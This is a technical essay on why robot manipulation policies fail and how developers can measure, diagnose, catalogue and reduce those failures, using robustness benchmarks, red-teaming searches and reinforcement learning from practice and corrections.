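Distribution shift can put a robot in an unfamiliar state before it moves. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of distribution shift in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark on which many models succeed in more than 90% of episodes. Those scores are weak evidence of performance in new conditions, since the test scenes are almost identical to the training scenes, as Zhou and colleagues point out. Fei and colleagues tested ten vision-language-action models, changing seven factors one at a time.

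The table's first column gives the average drop in success across those ten models. The other columns give success rates on the final benchmark for π0 and two newer models, MCF-Proto from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) and the model described in *ΔWAM* (2026).

| Factor changed | Average fall, ten models (points) | π0 | MCF-Proto | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 62 | 13.8% | 69.7% | 60.9% |
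| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 6.0% | 66.0% | 96.2% |
| Image noise | 40 | 79.0% | 84.0% | – |
| Object layout | 30 | 68.9% | 82.1% | 58.4% |
| Lighting | 30 | 85.0% | 98.3% | 86.8% |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 58.8% | 80.1% | 91.2% |
| Background | 23 | 81.4% | 93.3% | 94.1% |

The newer models are much more robust, but more to some changes than to others, so a model with a high overall score may still fail often at a particular site. ΔWAM has the highest overall score in its own comparison, 87.8%, but still fails in about four of ten episodes when the camera or the objects move. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a model whose robustness varies even more. Changes in lighting, background and image noise each lowered its success rate by less than two points, while moving the camera lowered it by 78.8 points, to 9.8%.

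*DIVA* (2026) reports that its final benchmark has 10,030 scenes, with at least 1,076 for each factor, so chance accounts for no more than about three percentage points in any success rate. But each scene runs only once per evaluation, so the results don't show whether repeating a scene would give the same outcome.

The percentages also depend on how large the changes are. They include moving the camera up to twice as far away or 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, though Fei and colleagues call them modest. Someone who bumps a camera mount is more likely to cause the smallest kind of change in the test, a turn of 2 to 10 degrees. Buyers should ask for results for changes of the size they expect on their site.

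### What the falls reveal about the policies

Changes in camera position and starting pose probably lower success rates so much because they change the relation between what the robot sees and how it has to move. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* points out that if a policy expresses its movements in fixed room coordinates, the same reach needs different numbers from every starting pose. Its model instead uses a local frame that depends on the observation. Xu and colleagues' policies, which predict movements relative to the hand, are a small test of a similar idea on a real robot. One picked up a cube in all 20 trials across four unfamiliar starting poses.

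Camera position also affects success. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the room camera and left the wrist camera on, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of episodes. With both cameras blacked out, success was close to zero. The wrist camera's close view changes little when the room lighting does. This helps explain why OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA, which use only the room camera, lost 50 to 72 percentage points under new lighting. OpenVLA-OFT lost 11 points under new lighting with a wrist camera and 27 without one.

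The small drop in success when instructions are reworded is weak evidence that the policies follow instructions. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction as with one. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, and the arm often fetched the original object. Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction to put salad dressing in a basket with a string of random letters, and the arm still fetched the salad dressing. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on the empty spot. A policy that ignores instructions can work for a robot with one fixed job, but not for a home robot that takes requests.

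Conditions at a site rarely change one at a time. Fei and colleagues also tested pairs of factors on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials per condition, and found that changing two together reduced success more than their separate effects would predict. For example, if new lighting alone left 90% of the successes and a moved object alone left 80%, the prediction for both would be 72% if the effects were independent. Single-factor tests help find the cause of a failure, but multiplying their results overestimates success when factors change together.

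Comparable tests on real robots are far smaller. They include the 20 trials from new starting poses and Cowling's comparison of two light levels, in which the change in light affected one policy much more than another. The sizes of the drops in success rate in simulation shouldn't be assumed to hold for a real arm, but they are a sensible guide to what to test first.

### Drift over weeks

Most of the causes so far can change the outcome from one minute to the next, but others develop slowly or suddenly and then persist. For example, gripper pads wear smooth, a camera shifts in its mount, or a supplier changes a box from matt to glossy. Drift might explain why one of Cowling's Diffusion Policy checkpoints did much worse when retested six days later, but one pair of tests can't rule out luck.

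Logs can help distinguish the two. The table lists the evidence each cause would be likely to leave in the logs, so a match suggests a cause but doesn't confirm it.

| Cause | Failure rate over time | Where the failures occur |
|---|---|---|
| Reset errors or sampling noise | Level, with failures scattered | In scenes that also succeed |
| Chunk conflict | Level | Where there are two good routes; commands jump between chunks |
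| Gripper wear | Rises slowly, falls after new pads | Slips of smooth or heavy objects, on one robot |
| Lost calibration | Jumps after a knock or a repair | Misses to the same side, on one robot |
| Changed packaging | Jumps when new stock arrives | One product, on every robot |
| Sunlight | Follows the hour and the season | Stations near windows |

Drift shows up sooner in a robot that works more. At 500 picks an hour for 16 hours, an arm that fails in 0.2% of picks has about 16 failures a day, give or take four. A doubling would stand out within a day. A rise to 0.25% means 20 failures a day, which is within the normal daily variation, so it takes a week or two to become clear. For the home robot that fails once a week, even a doubling would take a couple of months to detect. Its maker would do better to log something that can be measured in every episode, such as the force needed to hold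 an object or the distance between the gripper and the object's centre, because these can change long before the failure rate does.

### Finding the cause

A developer can narrow down the cause with three comparisons, all with the same checkpoint.

First, she repeats the same scene. She might choose five scenes, including some where the policy has failed, and run each ten times, using an overlaid picture to put the objects back in place. If a scene fails every time, its conditions are probably unfamiliar to the policy, and she can move on to the second comparison. If it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, she repeats it with several random seeds, running each seed more than once. If each seed gives a consistent result, but some succeed and others fail, sampling noise is the likely cause. She can also check this without moving the robot, by giving the policy one recorded image a hundred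 times and seeing whether the predicted movements split into different routes.

If the results stay mixed with the random numbers fixed, the video should show when successful and failed episodes start to differ. A difference before the robot touches anything suggests the reset is the cause, while one that appears only afterwards suggests contact is. To test for conflict between successive action chunks, the experimenter can let the robot execute more of each chunk before replacing it. Fewer failures would be consistent with either chunk conflict or compounding error, so she should also check whether the commands jump where one chunk replaces another. To test for compounding error, she can place the arm and objects as they were shortly before a failure and start the policy from there. If it usually fails from that position but succeeds from normal starts, it can't reliably recover from that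 position.

Second, she varies one factor at a time, starting with the camera and the starting pose, and restores the original scene between changes. She should increase each change in steps, because the size of the change that causes failure affects the fix: if the policy fails when the camera turns by 2 degrees, the camera needs a firmer mount, but if it fails only at 10 degrees, regular checks may be enough. If no single factor causes failures but the policy still fails at the site, she varies two factors at once.

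Third, she checks for changes over time by running the same 50 trials every week with a fixed set of reference objects and scenes. If the policy normally succeeds in 48 of them but one week succeeds in only 40, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the robot, its cameras or the room has probably changed. Replacing the gripper pads or recalibrating the camera, one at a time, should show which. If the reference results hold steady while failures in daily work increase, the change is more likely to be in the work itself, and she can test that by running the old packaging alongside the new.

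## Finding and explaining failures before deployment

Once a developer can find the cause of a single failure, she can start a failure catalogue, which lists the ways a policy has failed and the conditions, frequency and consequences of each. The catalogue helps her decide what to repair first. A buyer can also use it to check whether the developer already knew about the failures seen at the buyer's site.

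### Building a failure catalogue

The developer starts with the recordings of all episodes, including the successful ones. If half of the failures happened in sunlight, she can't tell whether the policy fails more often in sunlight until she knows what share of the successes happened there too.

She then divides the task into stages whose completion she can check on the recording. For the picking arm, these are starting to move, grasping an item, carrying it and releasing it in a box. For each failed episode, she notes the first stage that failed, which may come well before the episode ended. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a study of how policies recover from mistakes, describes a robot that missed a bowl and then carried its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate. A developer who recorded this as a placing failure might collect more demonstrations of placing, although the robot had failed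 to grasp the bowl.

Within each stage, she groups the failures by cause. If one packet slips while the arm carries it because it is too smooth to hold, and another slips because the gripper caught it by a corner, the two failures belong in different groups. If the cause is unclear from the video, she can repeat the scene without the suspected cause. Finally, she counts the failures in each group and gives the group a penalty based on severity.

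The table shows an invented catalogue from 200 picks by an early version of the picking arm. As before, the penalty is 1 for a call for help and 50 for a silent failure. It is 5 for a dropped or misplaced item and 20 for damage to the robot.

| Kind of failure | Stage | Failures | Penalty each | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper closes beside the item | Grasp | 14 | 1 | 14 |
| Packet slips out | Carry | 9 | 5 | 45 |
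| Arm never starts | Start | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Item lands across the edge of the box | Release | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Two items come up together and both ship | Grasp | 3 | 50 | 150 |
| Gripper crushes a carton, which ships | Grasp | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Cable catches on the bin | Carry | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Item sticks to a finger and the box ships empty | Release | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Arm lifts out the bin's divider | Grasp | 1 | 5 | 5 |
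| All failures | | 40 | | 360 |

Missed grasps are the most frequent failure, but double picks account for 42% of the total penalty. The developer should probably deal with double picks first, perhaps by putting a scale under the box. Her estimate of how often they happen is rough, since three in 200 is compatible with a true rate from 0.5% to 4.3%.

She can also look for the conditions in which each kind of failure occurs. Suppose 60 of the 200 picks involved smooth packets, and eight of the nine slips happened on those picks. That means the arm dropped 13% of smooth packets and 0.7% of everything else. If this pattern holds on new episodes, she can send smooth packets to another station. But the arm carried 52 of the 60 safely, so she still can't tell which smooth packets it will drop.

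### Editing images to predict failures

A catalogue built this way contains only failures that have already happened. Red teaming means deliberately looking for ways to make a system fail. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) look for failures without running the robot in new conditions. They take images from the start of ordinary episodes and have an image-editing model change one thing in each, such as the colour of the light or the objects on the table. A vision-language model compares four edited versions with the original and picks the best, or rejects them all.

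The method then measures how unfamiliar each edited image is to the policy. It feeds the image to the policy and calculates how far the numbers that represent the scene inside the policy are from those for ordinary training images. The threshold for "unfamiliar" is based on the policy's normal success rate. If the policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, the threshold is set so that 35% of ordinary images exceed it. If 90% of the images with a raised table exceed it, the method predicts a 10% success rate.

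The researchers checked the predictions in more than 500 trials on a real robot arm, with two policies and twelve changes: three colours of light, three table colours, four distracting objects, a person standing nearby and a different table height. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. The method ranked these two changes correctly, although many people might have guessed the opposite.

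With about 20 trials per condition, chance alone would produce an average error of about 10 points. The predictions for the first policy are therefore about as accurate as this test can measure, while those for the second are clearly worse. Both are far too coarse for the picking arm. With 100 edited images per condition, the lowest nonzero failure rate the method can predict is 1%, five times the arm's limit.

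Majumdar and colleagues point out that the method also can't find causes of failure that are invisible to the camera. In one of Agia's experiments, a robot had learned to slide a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Shifting the weight inside the bin made every attempt fail, but the bin looked the same, so an edited image could not have revealed the problem.

### Searching scenes and instructions

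Other methods let a program choose which scenes to try. *RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) starts from episodes with known changes and outcomes. It trains a network to place each episode on a kind of map, where episodes with the same outcome lie close together. A second policy then learns to move across this map towards failures. This second step needs no new robot trials, because RoboMD treats each point as having the same outcome as the nearest known episode.

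In simulation, this method judged 21 unseen changes with 61% to 80% accuracy, depending on the task. On a real arm, it correctly ranked four objects, one of them new to it, by how likely they were to cause failure. A random order would be right one time in 24, so this is encouraging, but the test didn't check how far the success rate would drop.

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searches for failures directly in a simulator. The program adjusts 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera, the lighting and the table's colours. If the instruction no longer matches the scene after a change, for example because a bowl has moved away from the plate it should be next to, the program moves the objects back just far enough to make it match again. It runs the policy four times in each scene and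 favours scenes that cause more failures than similar ones it has already tried. Scenes count as similar if they produce similar activity inside the policy, so the search collects different problems instead of many versions of one.

Three vision-language-action models succeeded in 96–98% of standard episodes but only 38–55% of episodes in scenes found this way. These rates don't estimate performance at any real site, because the program selected scenes where policies failed. A single failure in four attempts was enough for a scene to count as a problem. Some of the scenes may not be difficult, because a policy that succeeds 97% of the time has an 11% chance of failing at least once in four attempts. Zhao and colleagues used a real arm only to test policies they had retrained on successful episodes from the search, so it is unknown whether the scenes that caused failures in simulation would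 also cause them on hardware.

A search for failures can also vary the instructions given to the robot. In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, a picture of the scene and asked it for different ways to request a task. They tested the robot policy on each instruction in simulation, then gave GPT-4o the instructions on which the policy failed as examples for the next round. One policy's success rate dropped from 90% to 53% on one benchmark and from 79% to 3% on another, where the training instructions had followed fixed templates. Instructions that made this policy fail often made a second policy fail too.

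This method measures the drop in simulation instead of predicting it, and the study included no trials on a real robot. Some of the new instructions changed the task slightly. For example, "slide the pink block to the left" became a request to move it to the left side of the table, which could require a longer push. The policies tested are now old, and the LIBERO-Plus results showed that newer models handle ordinary rewording much better. Developers whose robots take spoken requests should still run such a search on their own models, but it would be wasted effort for an arm with one fixed instruction.

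Researchers have compared predicted success rates with real trials for only one of these four methods, image editing. None of the four estimates how often a condition will occur. If a policy fails whenever the table is 5 centimetres lower, but the tables at the site are bolted to the floor, the failure should be recorded with a frequency of zero. To estimate how often the policy will fail at a site, the developer needs to weight the failure rate in each condition by how common that condition is there.

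### Summarising many episodes in a graph

A person can watch 200 recordings, but a fleet of robots can produce that many in minutes. *Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, 2026) compresses recordings into a diagram that shows what the robot tends to do and what that leads to. The method requires only the policy, its recorded episodes and whether each one succeeded.

The method first averages the policy's internal representations over short windows of time, because single moments are noisy. It then groups similar windows from all episodes, with the developer choosing the number of groups. It treats each group as one behaviour, such as reaching for the bowl, and merges consecutive windows from the same group, so each episode becomes a short sequence of behaviours. A vision-language model writes a caption for each behaviour from sample images, then reviews all the captions together.

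The graph has a circle for each behaviour, plus one each for the start, success and failure. An arrow from one circle to another shows the share of times the first behaviour led directly to the second. If "reach for the bowl" occurs 50 times and "close the gripper beside it" follows ten times, the arrow between them shows 20%. More frequent behaviours have larger circles, and each circle's colour shows how often episodes containing that behaviour succeeded. Clicking on a circle plays the episodes from the moment the behaviour began.

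The method estimates how common a whole path is by multiplying the percentages along its arrows. This assumes that the robot's next behaviour depends only on its current one, which can be misleading. Suppose a robot takes a bowl from the top shelf in 30 episodes and from the bottom shelf in 30 others, then reaches for a fork. If it always gets the fork after the top shelf and never after the bottom one, the graph gives "reach for the fork" a 50% chance of success in both cases. Bauer and colleagues offer a branching tree as an alternative. It keeps the two histories separate but grows much larger when the policy does things in many different orders.

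They tested the graphs with 18 people, who examined 60 real episodes of each of three tasks and chose which demonstrations to collect next. The researchers had already collected 30 extra demonstrations for every option, retrained the policy on each set and measured the results, so they knew how good each choice was. Participants used the graph for one task and videos for another. For the third they could pick either, and 16 of the 18 picked the graph. Participants rated time pressure about 40% lower and effort about 38% lower with the graph than with videos.

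However, their choices were no better with the graph than with videos. The success rate of the options they chose fell short of the best option's by 0.9 percentage points more with the graph (95% interval, 6.1 points less to 8.5 points more). The graph may be more useful for thousands of episodes, which are too many to watch, but the study didn't test that.

The retraining results also show that a developer can correctly identify the steps where a policy fails and still not know which data would fix them. In the table-setting task, the original demonstrations never had the milk carton on the left, and only extra demonstrations with the carton there helped. In a long cooking task, extra demonstrations of any single step made no significant difference.

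### Tracing failures to demonstrations

Agia looks for the demonstrations that caused failures, rather than grouping the failures. Influence estimates approximate how removing a demonstration and retraining the policy would change its success rate, without any actual retraining. Measuring this directly for every demonstration would take hundreds of training runs.

The calculation estimates how much the probability of one action that the robot took in a test episode would change if one moment in a demonstration were given slightly more emphasis in training. It compares the direction in which the extra emphasis would push the policy's weights with the direction that makes the action more likely. It also accounts for how much the other demonstrations would limit that push.

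The method adds up these effects over all moments in the demonstration and all actions in the episode. It multiplies the sum by +1 if the episode succeeded and by −1 if it failed, then averages over all test episodes. Suppose a demonstration made the robot's actions more likely in all four test episodes, with a sum of 2 in each of three successes and 10 in the one failure. Its score is (2 + 2 + 2 − 10)/4 = −1, so the developer should consider removing it.

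Agia tested this on three real tasks, using 25 episodes to calculate the scores and 25 trials to evaluate each policy. In one task, a robot had to pull a book from a shelf. When another book lay on top, the robot should have pulled the lower one upright, but it often pulled it out flat and let the upper book fall. Most demonstrations of the flat pull had a white background, as did the test. Removing or selecting demonstrations by their scores raised success from 44% to 84%. The 95% intervals are 27–63% and 65–94%, so the improvement is very unlikely to be luck.

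In the recycling-bin task, two thirds of the demonstrations showed the robot sliding the bin, and the rest showed it picking the bin up first. After the hidden shift in weight, the original policy failed every time. The policy trained on the curated data picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84–88% of trials. On a third task, tying a rope around a cleat, curation raised the success rate by 38% on average.

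The researchers deliberately built flaws into these tasks. The tasks are a good test of whether the method can find a known cause, but large gains are more likely on them than on a typical dataset. In one simulated task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. In another, about 15% of the data was enough for the best result.

Influence estimates also work best on policies that fail often. If an arm fails in 0.2% of picks, 25 episodes have only a 5% chance of containing a failure. Without one, the method can find demonstrations that support successful actions, but it can't trace failures to demonstrations. A developer would have to collect rare failures first and then include enough successes for comparison. Estimating influence for the full dataset also takes about as much compute as training the policy.

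### Explanations in words and internal features

A vision-language model can watch a failed episode and accurately describe what went wrong without identifying the cause. In the bookshelf task, the white background influenced the robot's choice to pull out the lower book, but nobody could learn that from the failed episode alone. A video would show the upper book falling as the robot pulled out the lower one, which would suggest that the robot hadn't noticed the upper book. Another curation method in the same experiment, which learned to tell successful episodes from failed ones, appears to have wrongly attributed the failure to the stacked book.

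Tests of these models have often measured something easier than explanation. Agia found that GPT-4o recognised nine of ten failed attempts to push a chair, but recognising a failure doesn't require knowing its cause. Sagar and colleagues tested whether models could tell failing conditions from successful ones, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o's accuracy across three tasks was 32–57% without examples and 49–57% with five, while the method trained on the robot's own episodes reached 76–84%. The models date from 2024, so current ones may do much better, but a developer should test them before relying on their explanations.

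She could do this with her own catalogue by giving the model half of the failed episodes and asking what conditions caused the failures. She would then check those conditions against the other half and a sample of successes. "The packet was smooth" passes if the arm drops smooth packets more often than others in the episodes the model has not seen. "The gripper closed too late" may be true, but she can't use it to predict a failure before the episode starts. Even a condition that passes may only be correlated with the real cause, so she should also change it and see whether the failure rate changes.

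A policy's internal activity can also help explain its failures. Bauer and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Swann and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues, as evidence that the activity inside vision-language-action models encodes what the robot is doing and that researchers can use it to steer the robot. Steering is more informative than observation alone because it helps distinguish causes from side effects. A feature that is active before every missed grasp could be either, but if suppressing it prevents the misses, it is probably part of the cause.

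Bauer and colleagues' results suggest that this activity contains useful information, though not enough for a precise diagnosis. Grouping episodes by the policy's internal representation matched the true stages of a task better than grouping them by joint positions or by the output of a general vision model, but it scored only 0.23 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They also used the behaviour groups to estimate how far each held-out episode had progressed. When they paired successful episodes with failed ones, the final estimate was higher for the success in about 80% of pairs. This score requires the complete episode, so it measures how well the method recognises past failures rather than how well it predicts future ones.

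### How likely the next failure is to be new

A catalogue can make the next failure predictable only if it already contains a failure of that kind. To estimate how often it won't, the developer checks whether each of the 40 failures in the table is of the same kind as any of the other 39. For 36 of them, it is. The other four, such as the cable that caught on the bin, are each the only one of their kind, so the catalogue would not have covered them if they had happened last. The chance that the next failure is of an unseen kind is therefore about 4/40, or 10%.

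This is the Good-Turing estimate, which divides the number of kinds of failure that have occurred exactly once by the total number of failures. With only 40 failures, its standard error here is about 5 percentage points, so the true chance could easily be 2% or 18%.

The result also depends on how the developer defines a kind of failure. If she puts the four unusual failures into one group called "other", no kind has occurred exactly once and the estimate drops to zero, although the robot is no more predictable than before. If she instead treats each of the 14 missed grasps as a separate kind, the estimate rises to 45%. It is sensible to group two failures if the same repair or response would deal with both. Of Cowling's 877 failures, 48 fitted none of the named kinds, so the estimate can't exceed 5.5% even if all 48 were different. But the named kinds are broad, and a developer who knows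 only that the gripper closed without the ball doesn't know how to prevent that failure.

The estimate assumes that future episodes resemble the recorded ones. The developer can check this by running another 200 episodes under site conditions. If ten of the 40 failures in those episodes fit no kind in her catalogue, either the conditions have changed or her first estimate was too low.

A familiar kind of failure can still be unpredictable. In the invented catalogue, 36 of the 40 failures are of kinds that occurred more than once, but only the eight slips of smooth packets have a condition that the developer could check in advance. The double picks are well documented, but nobody knows which pick will bring up two items, and the arm doesn't signal it. The catalogue still helps the developer choose where to add a sensor or a failure detector.

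Kinds of failure that haven't been seen yet also limit how far repairs can lower the failure rate. The four one-off failures occurred in 200 episodes, so about 2% of future episodes should fail in ways that are missing from the catalogue. Even if the developer repaired all nine known kinds perfectly, the arm would still fail at about ten times its 0.2% limit. The one-off failures account for 35% of the total penalty, so she can't assume that the unseen ones will be minor.

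The repairs may also add new failures. When Zhao and colleagues retrained π0.5 on its successes in difficult scenes, its success rate rose from 38% to 82% on other scenes from the same search but fell from 98.4% to 95.6% on the standard tasks. A developer who retrains a policy therefore has to update the catalogue with episodes from the new policy.

The estimated rate of unseen kinds of failure would fall below 0.2% if fewer than ten kinds of failure appeared only once in 5,000 picks, which the arm can make in ten hours. At the early version's failure rate of 20%, she would have 1,000 failures to label, so it makes sense to repair the common kinds first.

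## Lowering the failure rate through practice and correction on the robot

Recording more demonstrations is the obvious way to fix a known failure, and at first it works well. Cowling's ACT models improved steeply up to 100 demonstrations, but going to 200 brought no measurable gain. One likely reason is that skilled operators seldom miss a grasp, so the recordings seldom show what to do after a miss. Physical Intelligence writes in *π∗0.6* (2025) that demonstrations easily get a robot to succeed half of the time, but that getting it to succeed every time is very hard.

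A policy's own failures are more informative, because they show the situations it actually gets into. However, they become rarer as the policy improves.

### The shortage of failures

To collect 100 failures, a developer needs about 500 episodes at a failure rate of 20% and about 10,000 at 1%. The picking arm makes 10,000 picks in 20 hours, but a robot that takes five minutes to assemble a box would have to work nonstop for 35 days, and the home robot would need 500 days. The 100 failures also have different causes, so a kind that makes up 5% of them gives the developer only five examples.

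Lowering the failure rate can be slow. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, a sceptical blog essay, reports that a Xiaomi robot that inserts self-tapping nuts went from a 90.2% success rate to 98% in about four months. The essay relays these figures without trial counts or test conditions, so they indicate the pace only roughly. They imply that the failure rate fell to about a fifth of its initial value. At the same pace, the robot would need another six months to reach a 0.2% failure rate, and probably longer, because each halving of the failure rate doubles the number of episodes per failure.

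The essay also argues that deployed robots produce less useful data than their makers hope. A robot has to succeed almost every time before a customer will keep it, and developers usually achieve this by narrowing the task until little new happens. This is a strong objection to the idea that warehouse work will teach robots general skills. It matters less to a buyer who wants one task done, although she will still have few failures for the robot to learn from.

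The developer can collect more failures by choosing where episodes start. If the arm fails in 40% of episodes that begin with a packet held by one corner, 250 such episodes produce about 100 failures. But she has to know about the situation first, so this doesn't help with kinds of failure that nobody has seen.

### Corrections during an episode

To collect corrections, an operator watches the policy work and takes over when she sees a mistake coming. She steers the robot out of trouble and hands back control. After a batch of episodes, the developer adds the operator's movements to the demonstrations and retrains the policy. The new policy makes different mistakes, which the operator corrects in the next batch. Roboticists call this human-gated DAgger, after DAgger, an older method in which the demonstrator supplies the right action for states the policy has reached. It should help because,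 by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's bound, the policy's loss depends on its mistake rate in the states it reaches.

The timing of each takeover affects what the policy learns. Suppose the gripper closes on the corner of a smooth packet and the operator takes over two seconds later. A policy trained to imitate the whole episode also learns the bad grasp, so a developer using plain imitation should keep only the operator's part. If the operator waits until the packet has fallen, the policy may learn to pick it up again but not to avoid dropping it.

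Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, the paper behind the company's post, add that taking over from the robot disrupts the episode, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that corrections do little to improve subtle qualities such as speed. Collecting corrections also takes a lot of supervision when failures are rare. At 500 picks an hour and a failure rate of 0.2%, an operator would watch the arm for about an hour to make one correction.

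A program can supply some of the corrections instead of a person. *Online Policy Improvement via Reliable Critics and Deployment-Aligned Data* (Lin, 2026) describes a method that keeps the main policy fixed while training small policies, through reinforcement learning, to adjust its movements. The small policies start from situations that the main policy has reached, and the developer then trains the main policy on recordings of their recoveries. This method needs no further human demonstrations, but the small policies have to find a recovery by trial and error.

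### Learning from success and failure

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, needs only a signal of whether each episode succeeded, but working out which of several hundred movements caused the result is difficult. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that can't fit the filter holder into an espresso machine because it picked the holder up at the wrong angle much earlier. Most methods therefore train a second network, called a critic or value function, to predict from the current situation how well the episode will turn out. If the prediction drops just after the grasp, the grasp was probably the mistake.

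*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), usually known as HIL-SERL, combined this kind of practice with corrections. A small policy and a critic learned from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and an operator's interventions. According to *RL Token*, such systems learned tasks with difficult contact within hours of robot time, but they trained small policies from scratch and so lacked the broad abilities of a vision-language-action model. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) objects that such methods use reinforcement learning for the whole task, including the easy parts, and don't explicitly handle changes in the scene's appearance.

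*ReF-HIL* (2026) compares a newer method with HIL-SERL and human-gated DAgger on five real tasks, each starting from 20 demonstrations. For some comparisons, it tests the final policies separately, without human intervention. Buyers should ask for success rates measured this way, because those recorded during practice may include episodes that a person rescued.

### How Recap trains a large model

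Amin and colleagues' method, Recap, applies corrections and reinforcement learning to a complete vision-language-action model. They first pretrain the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and fine-tune it on demonstrations of one task. They then repeat three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task many times, and people label each episode as a success or a failure. In some episodes, an operator also makes corrections.
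2. The researchers train a value function on all the data for the task. It predicts how many time steps remain until success, and gives a very low value to situations that lead to failure.
3. They train the policy on the same data, including the bad episodes, with an extra text input that marks each action as good or bad. When the robot works, this input always asks for good actions.

To decide which actions are good, the method compares the value function's predictions before and after them. Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs another 60 seconds to finish a box, and two seconds later it predicts 50. The robot has used two seconds and come ten seconds closer to finishing, so its actions gained eight seconds. If the prediction had risen to 75 because a flap sprang open, the actions would have lost 17 seconds. This gain or loss is called the advantage, and actions count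 as good if it exceeds a threshold set for the task. Operators' corrections always count as good, which assumes that the operators are competent.

Each round of training restarts from the pretrained model, not from the previous round's policy, because the researchers found that this helps prevent gradual drift. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts Recap to a humanoid shop robot that runs a different model, and also restarts training each round.

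### Results with π∗0.6

For folding T-shirts and shorts, the robots practised without corrections for two rounds of 300 episodes each. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the number of items folded per hour rose by 50% over the two rounds. At the test's limit of 200 seconds per item, the 600 episodes would take at most 33 robot hours. Box assembly needed more practice, with 600 unassisted episodes and 360 with corrections in each round. At ten minutes per box, two rounds would take up to 320 robot hours. Output fell after the first round, then rose to twice the starting level. The final policy succeeded about 90% of the time at folding the box and at labelling it.

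On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding button-up shirts, output more than doubled and the failure rate fell by about half. The final success rate was above 90% for espresso and below 90% for shirts. According to the company's post, the success rate for espresso more than doubled. That must be a different comparison, because a rise from under 50% to over 90% would cut failures at least fivefold, not by half.

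Output and success rose together, so the robots did not become faster by making more errors. But most of the remaining failures in box assembly were timeouts, so part of the gain in success may be due to the gain in speed. A factory that could wait longer for each box might see a smaller improvement in success.

The tests mostly covered what the robots had practised. In the clearest case, a T-shirt always lay flat in a position from which the earlier policy often wrongly folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 episodes, without corrections or new demonstrations, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. This is good evidence that practice can remove a known failure, but it doesn't show how the policy would handle a crumpled shirt. The comparisons also use only one final model per task, so they don't show how much the results of a second training run would differ.

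The paper reports that the robot made espresso for 13 hours, while the post says it ran from 5:30 in the morning to 11:30 at night, which is 18 hours. Either run is impressive for the hardware and the policy, but a robot can work without interruption and still spoil some drinks. The post also shows the robot assembling 59 boxes in a factory. Even if every box was perfect, the true failure rate could be as high as 5%.

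The successor, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (April 2026), claims that one general model performs as well as fine-tuned specialists. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the claim covers tasks with laundry, espresso and boxes, and that the developers label failed and slow recordings instead of discarding them. A general model could save a developer from training a specialist for each task. But matching the specialists doesn't improve on their reliability, and the specialists still failed in up to one episode in ten, and more often with button-up shirts.

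### Practising only the hardest stage

A developer can save robot time by practising only the stage that fails most. In *RL Token*, the large model stays frozen and handles the easy stages, while a small policy learns to adjust the large model's movements in difficult ones, such as fitting a screwdriver to a screw. Success at one difficult screw insertion rose from 20% to 65%. For plugging in an Ethernet cable, Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports two hours of training, including 15 minutes of robot movement. Half of the final policy's attempts were faster than any of the human demonstrations.

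On the same Ethernet task, fine-tuning on the operators' corrections alone reached about the same success rate, but the robot stayed slower. Corrections may therefore be enough when a policy is already competent and the buyer doesn't need more speed. HIL-SERL failed to learn this task. *RL Token* attributes the failure to HIL-SERL choosing one action at a time, so that a single success signal has to be traced back through hundreds of decisions.

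### Humanoid's claim of 99%

The highest success rates come from *KinetIQ Ascend*, the robot maker Humanoid's account of its own work. It describes reinforcement learning on a two-armed robot, starting from policies trained on demonstrations. The robot receives a reward for success and a penalty for errors that are easy to detect, such as a missed grasp. A delayed reward counts for less, so the policy also learns to work faster. If the force at the wrist is too high, the arm stops and retraces its last movements, and the episode ends, which teaches the policy to avoid such contact.

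| Task | Robot time | Success before and after | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a tote with both arms | about 4 days | 77.6% → 98.9% | 122 → 279 |
| Handing a bottle to a person | about 3 days | 80% → 98% | up 85% |
| Moving steel rings to a conveyor | about 5 days | 60% → 67% of grasps | 291 → 412 |

In the tote task, the robot lifts a tote, which may sit at any angle on a table, to chest height, but doesn't carry it anywhere or put it down. At the reported episode lengths, the robot could make 15,000 to 27,000 attempts in four days without pausing, so the improvement took a lot of practice even on this short task.

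Humanoid's text doesn't give the number of test episodes. A result of 98.9% requires at least 87, and with one failure in 87 the true failure rate could still be about 6%. Supporting a claim of 99% takes about 300 episodes without a failure. The company describes one training run per task and tested the tote policy on the task it had practised. Humanoid doesn't say how long the tote robot worked without help, although it reports that the ring-moving robot never needed an operator during its tests. Working faster did not make the robots less accurate in any of the three tasks. Still, at 279 totes an hour, a failure rate of 1.1% means about three failures an hour, which is too many if a person has to deal with each one.

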